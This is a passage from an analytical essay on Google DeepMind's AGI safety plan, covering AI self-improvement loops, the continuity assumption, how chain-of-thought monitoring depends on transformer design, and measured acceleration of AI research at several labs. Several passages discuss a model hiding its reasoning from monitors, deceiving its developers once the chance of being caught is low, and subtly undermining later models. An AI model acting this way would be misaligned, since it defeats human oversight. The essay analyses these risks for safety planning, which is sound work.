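That pressure may also explain why Hassabis's lab has been pursuing something he wasn't sure was desirable. By Davos he was referring to "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on", though he said it carried risks. According to Aesop Academy (2026), he said in May that "all the leading labs are quite focused on that".

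### Whether a loop with people in it counts

Shah and colleagues' growth model has AI doing all of the research, which is not what either man describes. But their planning assumption is about AI speeding up its own progress, and this can happen by degrees. Suppose that whenever people improve an AI system by one unit, the better system contributes a further improvement of g units, which leads to another of g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

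1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

and the AI's share of the total is exactly g.

| g | Total progress for each unit people contribute | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 per cent |
| 1 or more | no limit | |

At g = 0.5, a lab could truthfully credit AI with half its progress, but if its researchers stopped work, each round of improvement would be half as large as the last, so the feedback would not lead to a takeoff. Kavukcuoglu's statement fits any value of g from about 0.2 upwards, so a safety team can't use it to judge how close g is to 1.

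A partial loop still matters a great deal for the safety plan. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes progress five times as large for the same human effort, with people still in the loop. A safety team that waited for the loop to close before changing how it worked would miss most of that acceleration. Google DeepMind does list "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among the things AlphaEvolve has helped to advance, but it doesn't say which ones or how much AlphaEvolve helped.

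### Whether the loop could find the missing ideas

Hassabis acknowledged at Davos that self-improvement might make up for missing ideas. Fridman had earlier asked him whether systems that make small improvements might occasionally make a leap as well. One reason they might is that combining search with a language model can take a system beyond what people already know. Hassabis said that researchers in evolutionary computing in the 1990s never worked out how to evolve new properties, only combinations of what they had put in, and that foundation models might overcome this. DeepMind has since used AlphaEvolve on the building blocks of neural networks, which comes closer to inventing a new architecture than speeding up an old one does.

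His transformer test is useful because the transformer would have been easy to score. Google's researchers judged it by how well it translated and how much computing its training took, and a program could have measured both. The hard part was coming up with the idea. A search that altered the older word-by-word systems step by step might have had to pass through many versions worse than the original, and a search that keeps mostly the best-scoring programs tends to discard those. A search that relied on small tests could also miss the transformer, since its advantage is modest at small scale. If a small training run cost $100, Google could easily afford the $1 million needed to test 10,000 designs, but it couldn't afford to test all of them at full size.

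Some abilities on Hassabis's list would be easier for a lab to score than others. For continual learning, a lab could rerun old tests to check whether a model had forgotten old skills, but it might need a month to find out whether the model had learned an office job. For world models, it could compare a predicted video with what really happened. A loop that depends on automatic scores is therefore most likely to help with memory and world models, and least likely to help with invention, which has no such score.

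Hassabis also said at Davos that closing the loop might take AGI itself in some domains. If AGI in turn needs an idea that only a closed loop can find, neither can happen. A partial loop avoids this problem because people can supply the idea and AI can do much of the work that follows. At Stanford, Hassabis said that once something in AI works at all, researchers can usually find a way to improve it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. If AI-run experiments cut that to one or two years for the next idea, and somebody has the idea soon, Hassabis could consistently forecast AGI by 2029 while expecting one or two breakthroughs to be missing.

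## Would a missing breakthrough break the continuity the safety plan relies on?

Hassabis gives even odds that AGI needs one or two ideas on the scale of the transformer. Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on general ability rising without large jumps relative to inputs. Such an idea might lead the lab to train a model far more capable than any it had tested, depending on what the idea does and how well its first version works.

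The continuity assumption is about how much each AI system improves on the one before it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 407* (2025), summarised it as "locally continuous" development, without "phase change" jumps between successive systems. A breakthrough could therefore transform AI over five years without violating the assumption, if each model was only a moderate improvement on the last.

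### A new technique inside the current paradigm

Hassabis gives two examples of a breakthrough, the transformer and deep reinforcement learning. Both belong to the paradigm that Shah and colleagues assume will continue, and so would a third idea of that kind. Shah and colleagues give two examples of leaving the paradigm, systems that barely learn and emulated human brains, and Hassabis expects neither.

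One more algorithmic advance would not surprise Shah and colleagues either. They cite an estimate that the computation language models need to reach the same performance halves every eight months, and that estimate already averages over large and small ideas.

On this reading there is no conflict, but mostly because the paradigm is so broad. A safety team also needs to know whether its measures would still work after the change. In one of the most useful, labs read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to see what it is trying to do. This depends on the transformer, as Shah explained to 80,000 Hours. In a transformer, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and a later layer can send information back to an earlier one only by writing a token that the model then reads. A model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 dependent steps before it has to write anything.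 If a problem needs 10,000 such steps, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them.

Labs also have a commercial reason to keep this design. AI chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, so a network that reasoned through long internal chains would be slower to train.

Shah limited the argument to transformers. Earlier language systems carried a running memory from word to word without putting it into text, and a powerful modern network built that way could reason at length without writing it down. A lab could replace the transformer, stay in the current paradigm and on the expected capability trend, and still lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning, one of its best ways of catching misbehavior. In December 2025, Shah's median guess was that such monitoring would last another four or five years. Nine months later,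 he and Dragan warned that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become harder to read.

### A new method with its own scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique would probably follow its own scaling law, as transformers did compared with earlier networks. They write that such a technique "could represent a discontinuous improvement" on existing models, though they think this is unlikely.

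A simple model shows what the size of the jump would depend on. Let x be the number of tenfold increases in training computation since some starting point, and suppose that the present method gains one point of capability from each:

C_old = x

A new method gains two points from each tenfold increase, but is better than the old one only above some size x₀:

C_new = x₀ + 2(x − x₀)

If the largest training runs have reached x = 4 when a lab switches to the new method, capability jumps by 4 − x₀ points.

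| Size at which the new method starts to win (x₀) | Jump on switching | Extra computation the old method would have needed | Time that would have taken at the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 1 point | 10 times | about 11 months |
| 2 | 2 points | 100 times | about 23 months |
| 1 | 3 points | 1,000 times | nearly 3 years |

The last column uses the roughly elevenfold yearly growth in effective computation that the safety paper's figures imply.

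The jump is largest when the idea would already have worked on much smaller computers and nobody had thought of it. But such an idea is also the easiest to test with little compute. If x₀ is 2, a run at x = 3 uses a tenth of the compute of a full-sized run and already shows a lead of one point, so the lab can predict the full-sized result in advance. Small runs can't reveal the lead of an idea that wins only at the largest scale, but adopting such an idea speeds up progress from then on without causing a jump.

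So a lab that tests its own ideas on increasingly large models should rarely be surprised by the full-sized model's overall capability. It could still be surprised by particular abilities, which are much harder to predict than average performance. It also wouldn't see the small-scale results of a competitor's experiments.

A jump of two points may even be within the plan's limits. In April 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, described GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as relatively discontinuous jumps, at least as outsiders saw them. A comment on his post, written on behalf of the paper's authors, called them "firmly within our definition of continuity" and added that the plan should handle larger ones. GPT-3 used more than 100 times as much training computation as GPT-2, so the gap between those two models was about as large as the two-point jump in the table. But OpenAI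 knew how much more computation GPT-3 was getting.

### The transformer and the reasoning models

The transformer's first results look like a moderate improvement in quality and a larger one in training efficiency. The Google team that introduced it in 2017 tested it on translation. On a standard English–German test, the smaller of their two main models scored 27.3, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier single system, and took about a sixth of the computation to train. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a sixfold saving equals about 21 months of ordinary progress.

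The larger effects took years, as labs trained bigger transformers on more text. In image recognition, transformers were at first no better than the established networks. Shah and colleagues note that transformers overtook those networks only when researchers trained them on far more than the million images in ImageNet, the standard collection. But nobody can check how the transformer affected general ability in 2017, because the broad tests researchers now use to measure it, such as MMLU (2020), didn't exist.

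Reasoning models are a better test, since good measures existed by then. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. On doctoral-level science questions, o1 gained about 20 percentage points. Writing improved little or not at all, and on some language tasks people did not prefer the answers of the early version, o1-preview. The improvement was large in a few fields and small in others, which is roughly what the plan allows.

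Broader measures barely show a sudden jump. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its March 2025 study, o1-preview managed tasks of about 22 minutes, compared with 18 for an Anthropic model released three months earlier without that kind of training. But Epoch AI's analysis of its combined capability index, published in December 2025, found that the best models had been improving nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, a few months before o1-preview came out. The nearly straight line that Shah described to 80,000 Hours covers a longer period, over which a change of that size is easy to miss.

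The simple model predicts a bend in the trend when a method starts to outperform others at about the current scale. The bend doesn't show whether capability rose faster relative to inputs, because labs were also spending much more on reinforcement learning and on the computation models use while answering. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power o1's training took. If it was small compared with the computing power used to train the underlying model, o1 was a considerable jump relative to inputs in mathematics, though not in every area.

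There was also a way to see it coming. According to the transcript in *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah cited work by Neel Nanda and others showing that a substantial part of reasoning training teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it had already learned from text. If so, the ability was partly there before o1, though unreliable, and repeated attempts would have revealed it. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is

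1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

That precedent is less reassuring for continual learning. A model whose weights stay fixed will not permanently learn a job, no matter how many attempts it gets. Researchers can measure some of the abilities involved, such as how well a model learns from examples in its context window, but they cannot sample an existing model to see what it would do after six months of learning at work.

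### One idea that improves everything

Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate a sudden improvement in a narrow ability, because the abilities that have not improved will still limit the system. A breakthrough in continual learning might not be that narrow. A model that could learn a workplace's routines as quickly as a new employee might become much more useful in law, accounting and software at about the same time.

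A model with continual learning would also keep improving after release. If a company ran 1,000 copies in different jobs for a month and combined what they learned, the model would gain about 83 years of work experience without a new training run. This may still fit approximate continuity, because the experience is data, which the paper counts as an input, so capability would not have jumped relative to inputs. But the model in use would differ from the one the lab tested. Google DeepMind's practice of relying on a test from last month assumes that little has changed since then. The lab would have to repeat its tests after a model had learned a certain amount, as well as whenever it trained a new one.

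Whether this would be abrupt depends on how good the first working version is. That version might remember a few facts reliably but lose old skills after a week. If researchers then needed several generations to make skills last for months, the improvement could affect every field and still be gradual. The danger is a method that is already good when it first works at full scale, perhaps because a lab had AI systems run thousands of small experiments before training a large model.

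### What the paper leaves for later

Shah and colleagues prepare for some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence about how the abilities those risks require will arise. Several of the abilities that Hassabis says are missing are among those the deferred risks require, or close to them.

| Ability Hassabis considers missing or incomplete | Related risk in the safety paper | What Shah and colleagues do about it |
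|---|---|---|
| Continual learning and long-term memory | goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns | defer it, and monitor how well AI learns new things quickly |
| Inventing theories and concepts | learning during use that is strong enough to produce new concepts, which they list under superintelligence | defer it |
| Self-improvement without people | AI doing the kinds of AI research that people do | prepare for it |
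| | AI editing its own weights | defer it |
| Planning over long periods | agents that pursue harmful aims | prepare for it with oversight, monitoring and limits on the tools an agent can use |
| Understanding and acting in the physical world | robots that give a misaligned system new ways to do harm | apply the same general approach, with different details |

Goal drift can happen because a model's goals depend on the concepts it uses to understand the world. If it revises those concepts while working, a goal expressed in the old ones may no longer have a clear meaning, and the model has to reinterpret it. This is known as an ontological crisis. Suppose a medical system learned in training to keep patients healthy, and later learns enough biology to split its notion of health into forty separate measurements that sometimes conflict. Its developers would not know which combination it would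 now pursue. Shah and colleagues write that this much change during use could invalidate "any training-based safety".

They give several reasons for thinking this is not an immediate problem. Reasoning during use currently seems much too weak to cause an ontological crisis. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2020 that AI would probably lag behind people for a long time at meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The ARC-AGI benchmark tests that skill with puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Current architectures also give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning so that labs can train them on many chips at once, which means the dangerous kind of learning might not arise "without significant architectural innovation".

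This conflicts directly with Hassabis's view. His yardstick for a breakthrough is the transformer, an architectural innovation, and learning after training is at or near the top of his list. The breakthrough he has in mind could therefore remove a main reason for deferring the problem of goal drift. The evidence about ARC-AGI had also begun to change by the time the paper came out. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of the benchmark within the organisers' spending limit, and the organisers have since produced harder versions. Mowshowitz suspected in April 2025 that the paper was already wrong to treat goal drift as distant.

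The paper's target creates another difficulty. Shah and colleagues plan for Exceptional AGI, a system as good as the best 1 per cent of skilled adults, and the Levels of AGI scheme that defines it requires a system to be able to learn new skills. They say their approach covers "learned novel concepts", but when they discuss superintelligence they defer learning during use that can produce novel concepts, even though they note that people have this ability.

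Part of the contradiction goes away because the plan can cover new concepts a model learns in training without covering those it works out in use. The paper focuses on what models learn by gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights in training. If a model acquires a concept this way, even one that no human has, developers can use other copies of the model to explain it and can penalise bad behaviour based on it. If the model works out the concept while doing a customer's task, the developers may not see this happen.

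This works for short tasks. On a task that lasts months, much of what a lawyer or scientist at the 99th percentile does is learn about the case or problem. A system that couldn't learn this way would match them only on tasks that require little learning, and it's unclear whether those would still be a "wide range" of tasks. Shah and colleagues would have to either accept a lower target than the name suggests or include some of the deferred risks in the plan.

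The same section has a similar gap on self-improvement. Shah and colleagues don't expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future. But Hassabis wants a technique that changes the model over time. With such a technique, an agent that chooses its tasks and what to keep in memory would partly decide how its weights change, even though a training program makes the changes. Continued training can also serve safety, and the paper lists online training after deployment as one way to correct a model that behaves badly in new situations. In that case, the lab controls what the model learns, rather than the agent.

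### How much warning there would be

Shah and colleagues reply that, because progress is continuous, they expect that deferred risks "will still be foreseen before they are realized in practice", provided safety research speeds up too. Safeguards are also much easier to design once researchers know how an ability works. A team that had spent 2020 preparing for AI that learned mainly by playing games would have had to redo much of its work for language models.

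This argument works well when an ability is ten years away. But in October 2026 Hassabis forecast AGI in 2028 or 2029, and any breakthrough it needs would have to come earlier. Shah's team looks at most five years ahead, so if Hassabis is right, the abilities on his list fall within that period and the lab's own rule suggests preparing for them now. Legg's estimate of even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 supports the same conclusion. Someone who thinks AGI is ten or more years away could reasonably leave goal drift for later, though that was easier to defend in April 2025.

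Reasoning models are an example of how much warning a safety team might get. OpenAI published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning in May 2023, more than a year before it announced o1, so people who followed the literature had a clue. But Google released its first experimental reasoning model three months after o1-preview came out in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one a month later. A safety team at a rival lab could have as little as three months between learning that a method works and having to deal with it in its own products.

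A few months gives a lab little time to change how it trains its models. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a single version of Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, including safety, speed and the ability to use many languages. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others, so the lab can make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can more quickly change the separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, because doing so doesn't alter the model itself. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests does little about an agent whose aims have slowly shifted.

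Researchers could do some preparation without knowing how the breakthrough will work. They could repeatedly retrain today's models on records of the models' own work and measure whether refusals, honesty and willingness to accept correction change over hundreds of rounds. The results might not carry over exactly to a better method, but they would show which changes to look for, and researchers could run the same tests on the method's first version. The effort would be small compared with the risk of having no tests when a competitor announces that continual learning works.

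### Critics who expect a sudden arrival

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in writing whether AI would advance gradually, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero as evidence against this. The recent program had reportedly learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, far less than earlier programs needed. DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same line of work, so it was surprising that someone else suddenly advanced the frontier. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time.

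EfficientZero was a large gain, but only in how quickly a program learned a set of simple games. It did not produce a general system, and language models, which improved along a different path, became far more important. It therefore fits the plan's allowance for narrow surprises. It is still a concern because learning quickly from little experience is much of what continual learning requires, and a similar gain in a general system would have broad effects.

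A deeper objection is that the history of ships and bridges is not evidence about whether there is a fairly simple algorithm that learns as well as a person and runs on affordable computers. That is a fact about computation, and progress in other technologies could have been just as gradual whether or not such an algorithm exists. Some researchers think it does exist and that a small team might find it, making language models obsolete within a short time.

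The best reason to expect continuity even with a missing breakthrough is that the historical record is evidence about how people find things. Even if a superb algorithm exists, researchers will probably find a poor version of it first, and that version will produce a weaker AI before the good one produces a strong AI. Many people will also try to combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. The field has already changed approach once, around 2020, when attention moved from game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning to language models, and benchmark trends did not break. But language models were weak when they first appeared, and the more computing power labs have when the next idea comes, the sooner they can turn its poor version into a good one.

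This exchange also shows how people can agree about continuity and still disagree about safety. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error might be on the same capability trend as a language model but have quite different motives. Methods such as training on human feedback, examining a model's internal workings and restricting its access may also work on such an AI, but reading its thoughts in English probably would not if it had never learned to think in English.

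### How much the continuity assumption has to support

Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing its assumptions and accepted most of them, but called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He thinks it is reasonable to plan mainly for continuous progress, but objects that a lab also needs a plan in case the assumption is false, and that the paper doesn't define how large, frequent or general a jump would have to be. The reply about GPT-3 and its successors partly answers the second point by saying that jumps of that size are acceptable, but it doesn't set an upper limit. The replier also conceded that the authors could be wrong about jumps.

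Mowshowitz thinks the lab's current plan for a sudden leap is to push "the big red alarm button". He wants it settled beforehand who may push the button and what happens next, since there would be great pressure not to push it. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team currently has an advisory role. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Dragan, who can recommend against launching it, but Pichai can overrule them.

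Shah opposes firm public commitments because the best safety measures change as research advances. He said that a few years ago people wanted to add alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with that research, and now they would rather remove it. This is a good reason not to promise a particular technique, but a less convincing reason not to decide in advance who can stop a training run, because that decision doesn't depend on the latest research. As a safeguard, Shah prefers outside auditors with enough access to judge the details, and they could also report whether the lab had a workable emergency procedure.

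Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that some form of the assumption was reasonably likely to be true, but not likely enough to rely on in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use. This criticism is narrower and harder to answer. If a lab puts a 10 per cent chance on a large jump during the period that matters, continuity is a sensible basis for deciding what to work on first, but a poor one for concluding that a system can't cause a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues mostly use the assumption to set priorities, but skipping a fresh test because last month's model was well below the alarm level is closer to using it as evidence of safety.

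Even smooth progress may not be enough for the safety plan. Mowshowitz argues that behaviour can change abruptly when capability rises gradually, because a strategy becomes worth trying once it can succeed. A model that would be caught deceiving its developers 60 per cent of the time may have a good reason to behave, but a later model that would be caught 2 per cent of the time may not, even if several small improvements separate them. Tests of the earlier model would show honest behaviour but not whether the model was honest or was avoiding being caught.

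Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview for 80,000 Hours. He thinks companies' plans for keeping AI aligned might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

Shah accepts part of this. He told Wiblin that at some point AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that safety methods have to keep working past that point, including against a system that waits until it can succeed. He also said that the good behaviour of current models is not much evidence about superhuman ones. But he says researchers can start work beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as judging work that people can't follow or seeing what a network is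 computing. How much they can learn in time depends partly on the breakthrough. If the next system's reasoning is as readable as today's, their methods have a chance to improve along with the models. If the breakthrough hides that reasoning, they may have to rely on tools for examining a network's insides, which were still immature when the plan came out.

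## Has AI already sped up DeepMind's progress?

Kavukcuoglu gave no numbers when he discussed self-improvement in November, but his lab had published some numbers six weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with the first Gemini 4 model in October, has a section on the risks of AI that does AI research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved.

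"End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model. AI can make one stage of that path much faster without making the next model arrive sooner, which is why people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop in July 2025. Its report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, describes some observers who see labs' growing use of AI as a sign that fully automated research is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Counting how much AI a lab uses won't show which group is right, so Google also tried to measure the outcome.

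### How the General Capability Index works

The outcome measure is the General Capability Index, one score for a model's overall ability that Google calculates from 123 models and 92 benchmarks. It is the same general kind of measure as the index that Shah worked on with Epoch AI, whose method shows how many tests can produce one number. Every model m gets a capability C_m, and every benchmark b gets a curve that predicts the score at each capability:

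expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b · (C_m − d_b)))

Here d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and a_b is how steeply scores rise around that point. A program adjusts all these values together until the curves fit the known results as well as possible. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and steepness 2, models with capabilities 1, 3 and 4 should score 12, 88 and 98 per cent. The benchmark therefore separates the first two models well but the last two poorly.

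With 123 models and 92 benchmarks there are 11,316 possible pairs, but a method like this doesn't need a result for each. An old model and a new one can be compared without a shared benchmark if each shares one with a model released between them.

The index can be no better than its benchmarks, and developers train their models on similar tasks. It could rise for years without showing whether models had gained the abilities on Hassabis's list that are hardest to score, such as invention.

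### The trend and Argon's place on it

The index has risen almost linearly since late 2024, by about 0.1 points a month. Argon scored about 3.3, above that trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment.

Outside reporting supports the first part of that explanation. According to Turing Post, Alphabet's chief executive said on the second-quarter earnings call that Gemini 4 was the company's largest training run ever, and Alphabet expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion. "Organisational investment" is harder to check. It could mean more staff, a reorganisation, or time spent building AI tools for researchers, and some people would count the last of these as AI's contribution.

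The size of Argon's improvement depends on which model it is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on a different index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. But Argon was only 12 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out between the two. Google had released no model above the Flash class for more than seven months, so anyone who followed only its largest models would have seen one big step instead of the several smaller ones the lab saw.

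### Why writing most of the code may not change the pace

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but this includes code that programmers request piece by piece and then correct. In September 2026, AI agents made 11.9 per cent of code changes without a person steering or contributing, up from 7.5 per cent in April.

That increase implies little extra output. If people were involved in the same number of changes in both months, and agents' additional changes were all work that nobody would otherwise have done, the total would have risen by only about 5 per cent, since 92.5/0.881 is 105. If the odds of an agent making a given change keep growing at the same rate, agents will make half of all changes in about spring 2028. That forecast rests on only two data points, but it gives an idea of how far the lab was from handing the work over to agents.

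Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes up a fraction f of a project's time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of project time spent writing code | Writing twice as fast | Writing ten times as fast | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 30 per cent | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
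| 50 per cent | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |

Even these gains apply only to the researchers' labour. If labour and experiments contribute equally to progress, and labs can partly substitute one for the other, a team whose labour becomes 1.43 times as productive makes progress about 1.2 times as fast with the same chips. On Google's index, that would be 0.12 points a month instead of 0.10.

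Easier coding may also lower the average quality of the ideas researchers test. When code took a lot of work to write, they tested the ideas they thought most promising. If code is easier to write, they can test more ideas, but the extra ones are those they would previously have rejected, and each test still uses chips.

Much of the code has little to do with making Gemini better, either. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Chrome's engineers used Argon to separate the browser's core handling of webpages from a folder of about 6 million lines of old code, and finished months of work in weeks. Other results are closer to AI research. Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models, ran 2.85 times as fast after Argon worked on it, and models that need less computing to run leave more for experiments. Google's software engineers also submitted over 35 per cent more agent-written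 code when they used Argon, and had to withdraw nearly a third fewer changes. These gains came from using the new model, so most of their effect on research would have come after the period that the Argon report measures.

Google also tested its models on 74 research-engineering tasks. If a model succeeds on half of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the test can detect large differences but not moderate ones. Models also often do much more on well-defined tasks like these than in daily work.

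Naam (2026) emphasises that difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using METR's measure of task length, Naam extrapolated from benchmarks that the best models of September 2026 could handle tasks of 26.7 hours with an 80 per cent success rate. That is 177 times the figure Naam takes from Google's data on real work inside the company, and 133 times the figure for OpenAI, which implies about nine minutes for Google and twelve for OpenAI.

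If Naam is right, that would help explain why agents make so few changes on their own. But an 80 per cent standard is strict when the tasks are messy. If 15 per cent of real requests are impossible as written, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to meet the standard, and a person given the same requests might also fail. A model that is reliable only for nine minutes can still save its user hours if its work is quick to check.

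### Google's thresholds for faster research

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to watching for this kind of acceleration. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version has two such levels for machine-learning research.

A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google research team that is improving AI, at about the same total cost. The framework recommends stricter security for the automation level because anyone who stole such a model and had enough chips could quickly build much more powerful ones.

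The acceleration threshold depends on whether progress has already sped up, so it is harder to trigger by mistake than a threshold based on what a model might do. But the lab can confirm it only after the faster progress shows up in the data. The framework also doesn't specify how much faster counts as "substantially" faster.

Anthropic's policy sets its equivalent threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that automated research plausibly explains the difference and extra computing does not (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On Google's index, that would mean about 0.2 points a month if late 2024 and 2025 are the baseline.

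Google's finding of no significant acceleration implies that Argon had not met the first threshold, but it doesn't rule out other dangers that Google associates with AI research. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists several, including the risk that a capable but untrustworthy AI assistant could subtly undermine the development of later models. That risk depends on how much work the lab gives to AI and how carefully people check it, so a lab whose code comes mostly from AI could face it even if its progress stayed on trend.

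### What a straight line can show

An index of this kind has no natural unit. In Epoch AI's formula, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The equal spacing of the points comes from the choice of curve. Someone could instead report E = e^C, which ranks the models in the same order and, with a suitably altered curve, would fit the test results equally well. A steady rise of 0.1 points a month in C would then become exponential growth in E, by a factor of 3.3 every year. So "steady" means steady on the scale Google chose. The index can still show a change of pace, because a sudden bend would appear on either scale, but it can't show whether each step adds the same amount of real ability as the last.

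A straight line over time also doesn't show steady returns to inputs, which is what the safety plan's assumption of approximate continuity is about. Inputs were growing over the whole period. The index rose by 1.2 points a year, and how much each tenfold increase in inputs contributed depends on how quickly they grew:

| Growth in inputs over a year | Tenfold increases over a year | Points gained per tenfold increase |
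|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 8 times | 0.90 | 1.3 |

If growth in Google's inputs sped up from fourfold to eightfold while the index stayed on its trend line, each doubling of inputs raised the index by a third less than before. If growth instead slowed to 2.5-fold, each doubling raised it by about 50% more. Google's explanation of Argon's score fits approximate continuity, since a model that gets unusually large inputs should score above a trend line plotted against time. To test the assumption, Google would have to plot the same scores against computing power and research effort.

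AI could also be helping to keep the index on a straight line. Suppose that harder research would have slowed progress by a fifth over a year, but AI made the work a quarter faster. Since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1, the index would continue on the same line and show no acceleration, even though progress would have been a fifth slower without AI.

Google's line begins in late 2024, after much of the speed-up on other measures had happened. Progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on METR's measure became 40 per cent faster that October. Google's progress since late 2024 may therefore have been steady at an already fast pace.

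A modest acceleration within the period could also be hard to see. If the index rose by 0.08 points a month for eleven months and then by 0.12 for the next eleven, a 50 per cent increase in pace, the best straight line through all 22 months would have a slope of 0.10. The true path would never be more than 0.11 points from that line, about one month of progress, and individual models probably scatter around the line by more than that. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges a related limit in its own method, which looked for a single date at which progress sped up, although real accelerations may be more gradual.

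Google's result is still informative. If progress had tripled in speed at the start of 2026, the index would have gained an extra 1.8 points by the end of September, far too many to miss. The data are good evidence against a very fast loop at Google before autumn 2026, but weak evidence against a slow one.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR reached a different result for Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals. Its staff examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

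Most of the numerical evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

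METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On that guess, AI's share of total progress is smaller. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or 38 per cent of the total. With the lowest estimate of the new pace, 1.1, AI's share is 7 per cent, and with the highest, 2.9, it is 52 per cent.

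Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, although the company wrote in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on AI's contribution continuing to compound, for which there is much less evidence than for a doubling so far. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

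Google and Anthropic may have progressed at different speeds, but they may also be closer than their conclusions suggest. The analytical choices that yield 1.1 for Anthropic would have shown no significant acceleration there either, and looking for a bend in October 2025 might reveal a small one in Google's data.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has released a kind of measurement that avoids some of the problems of benchmarks. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In this case the text was OpenAI's own code. For N tokens, the loss is

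L = −(1/N) · Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a 50 per cent chance every time, L is 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, in this case 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss has a real unit, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as models get every question right, though it can't fall below the level set by the unpredictability of the text.

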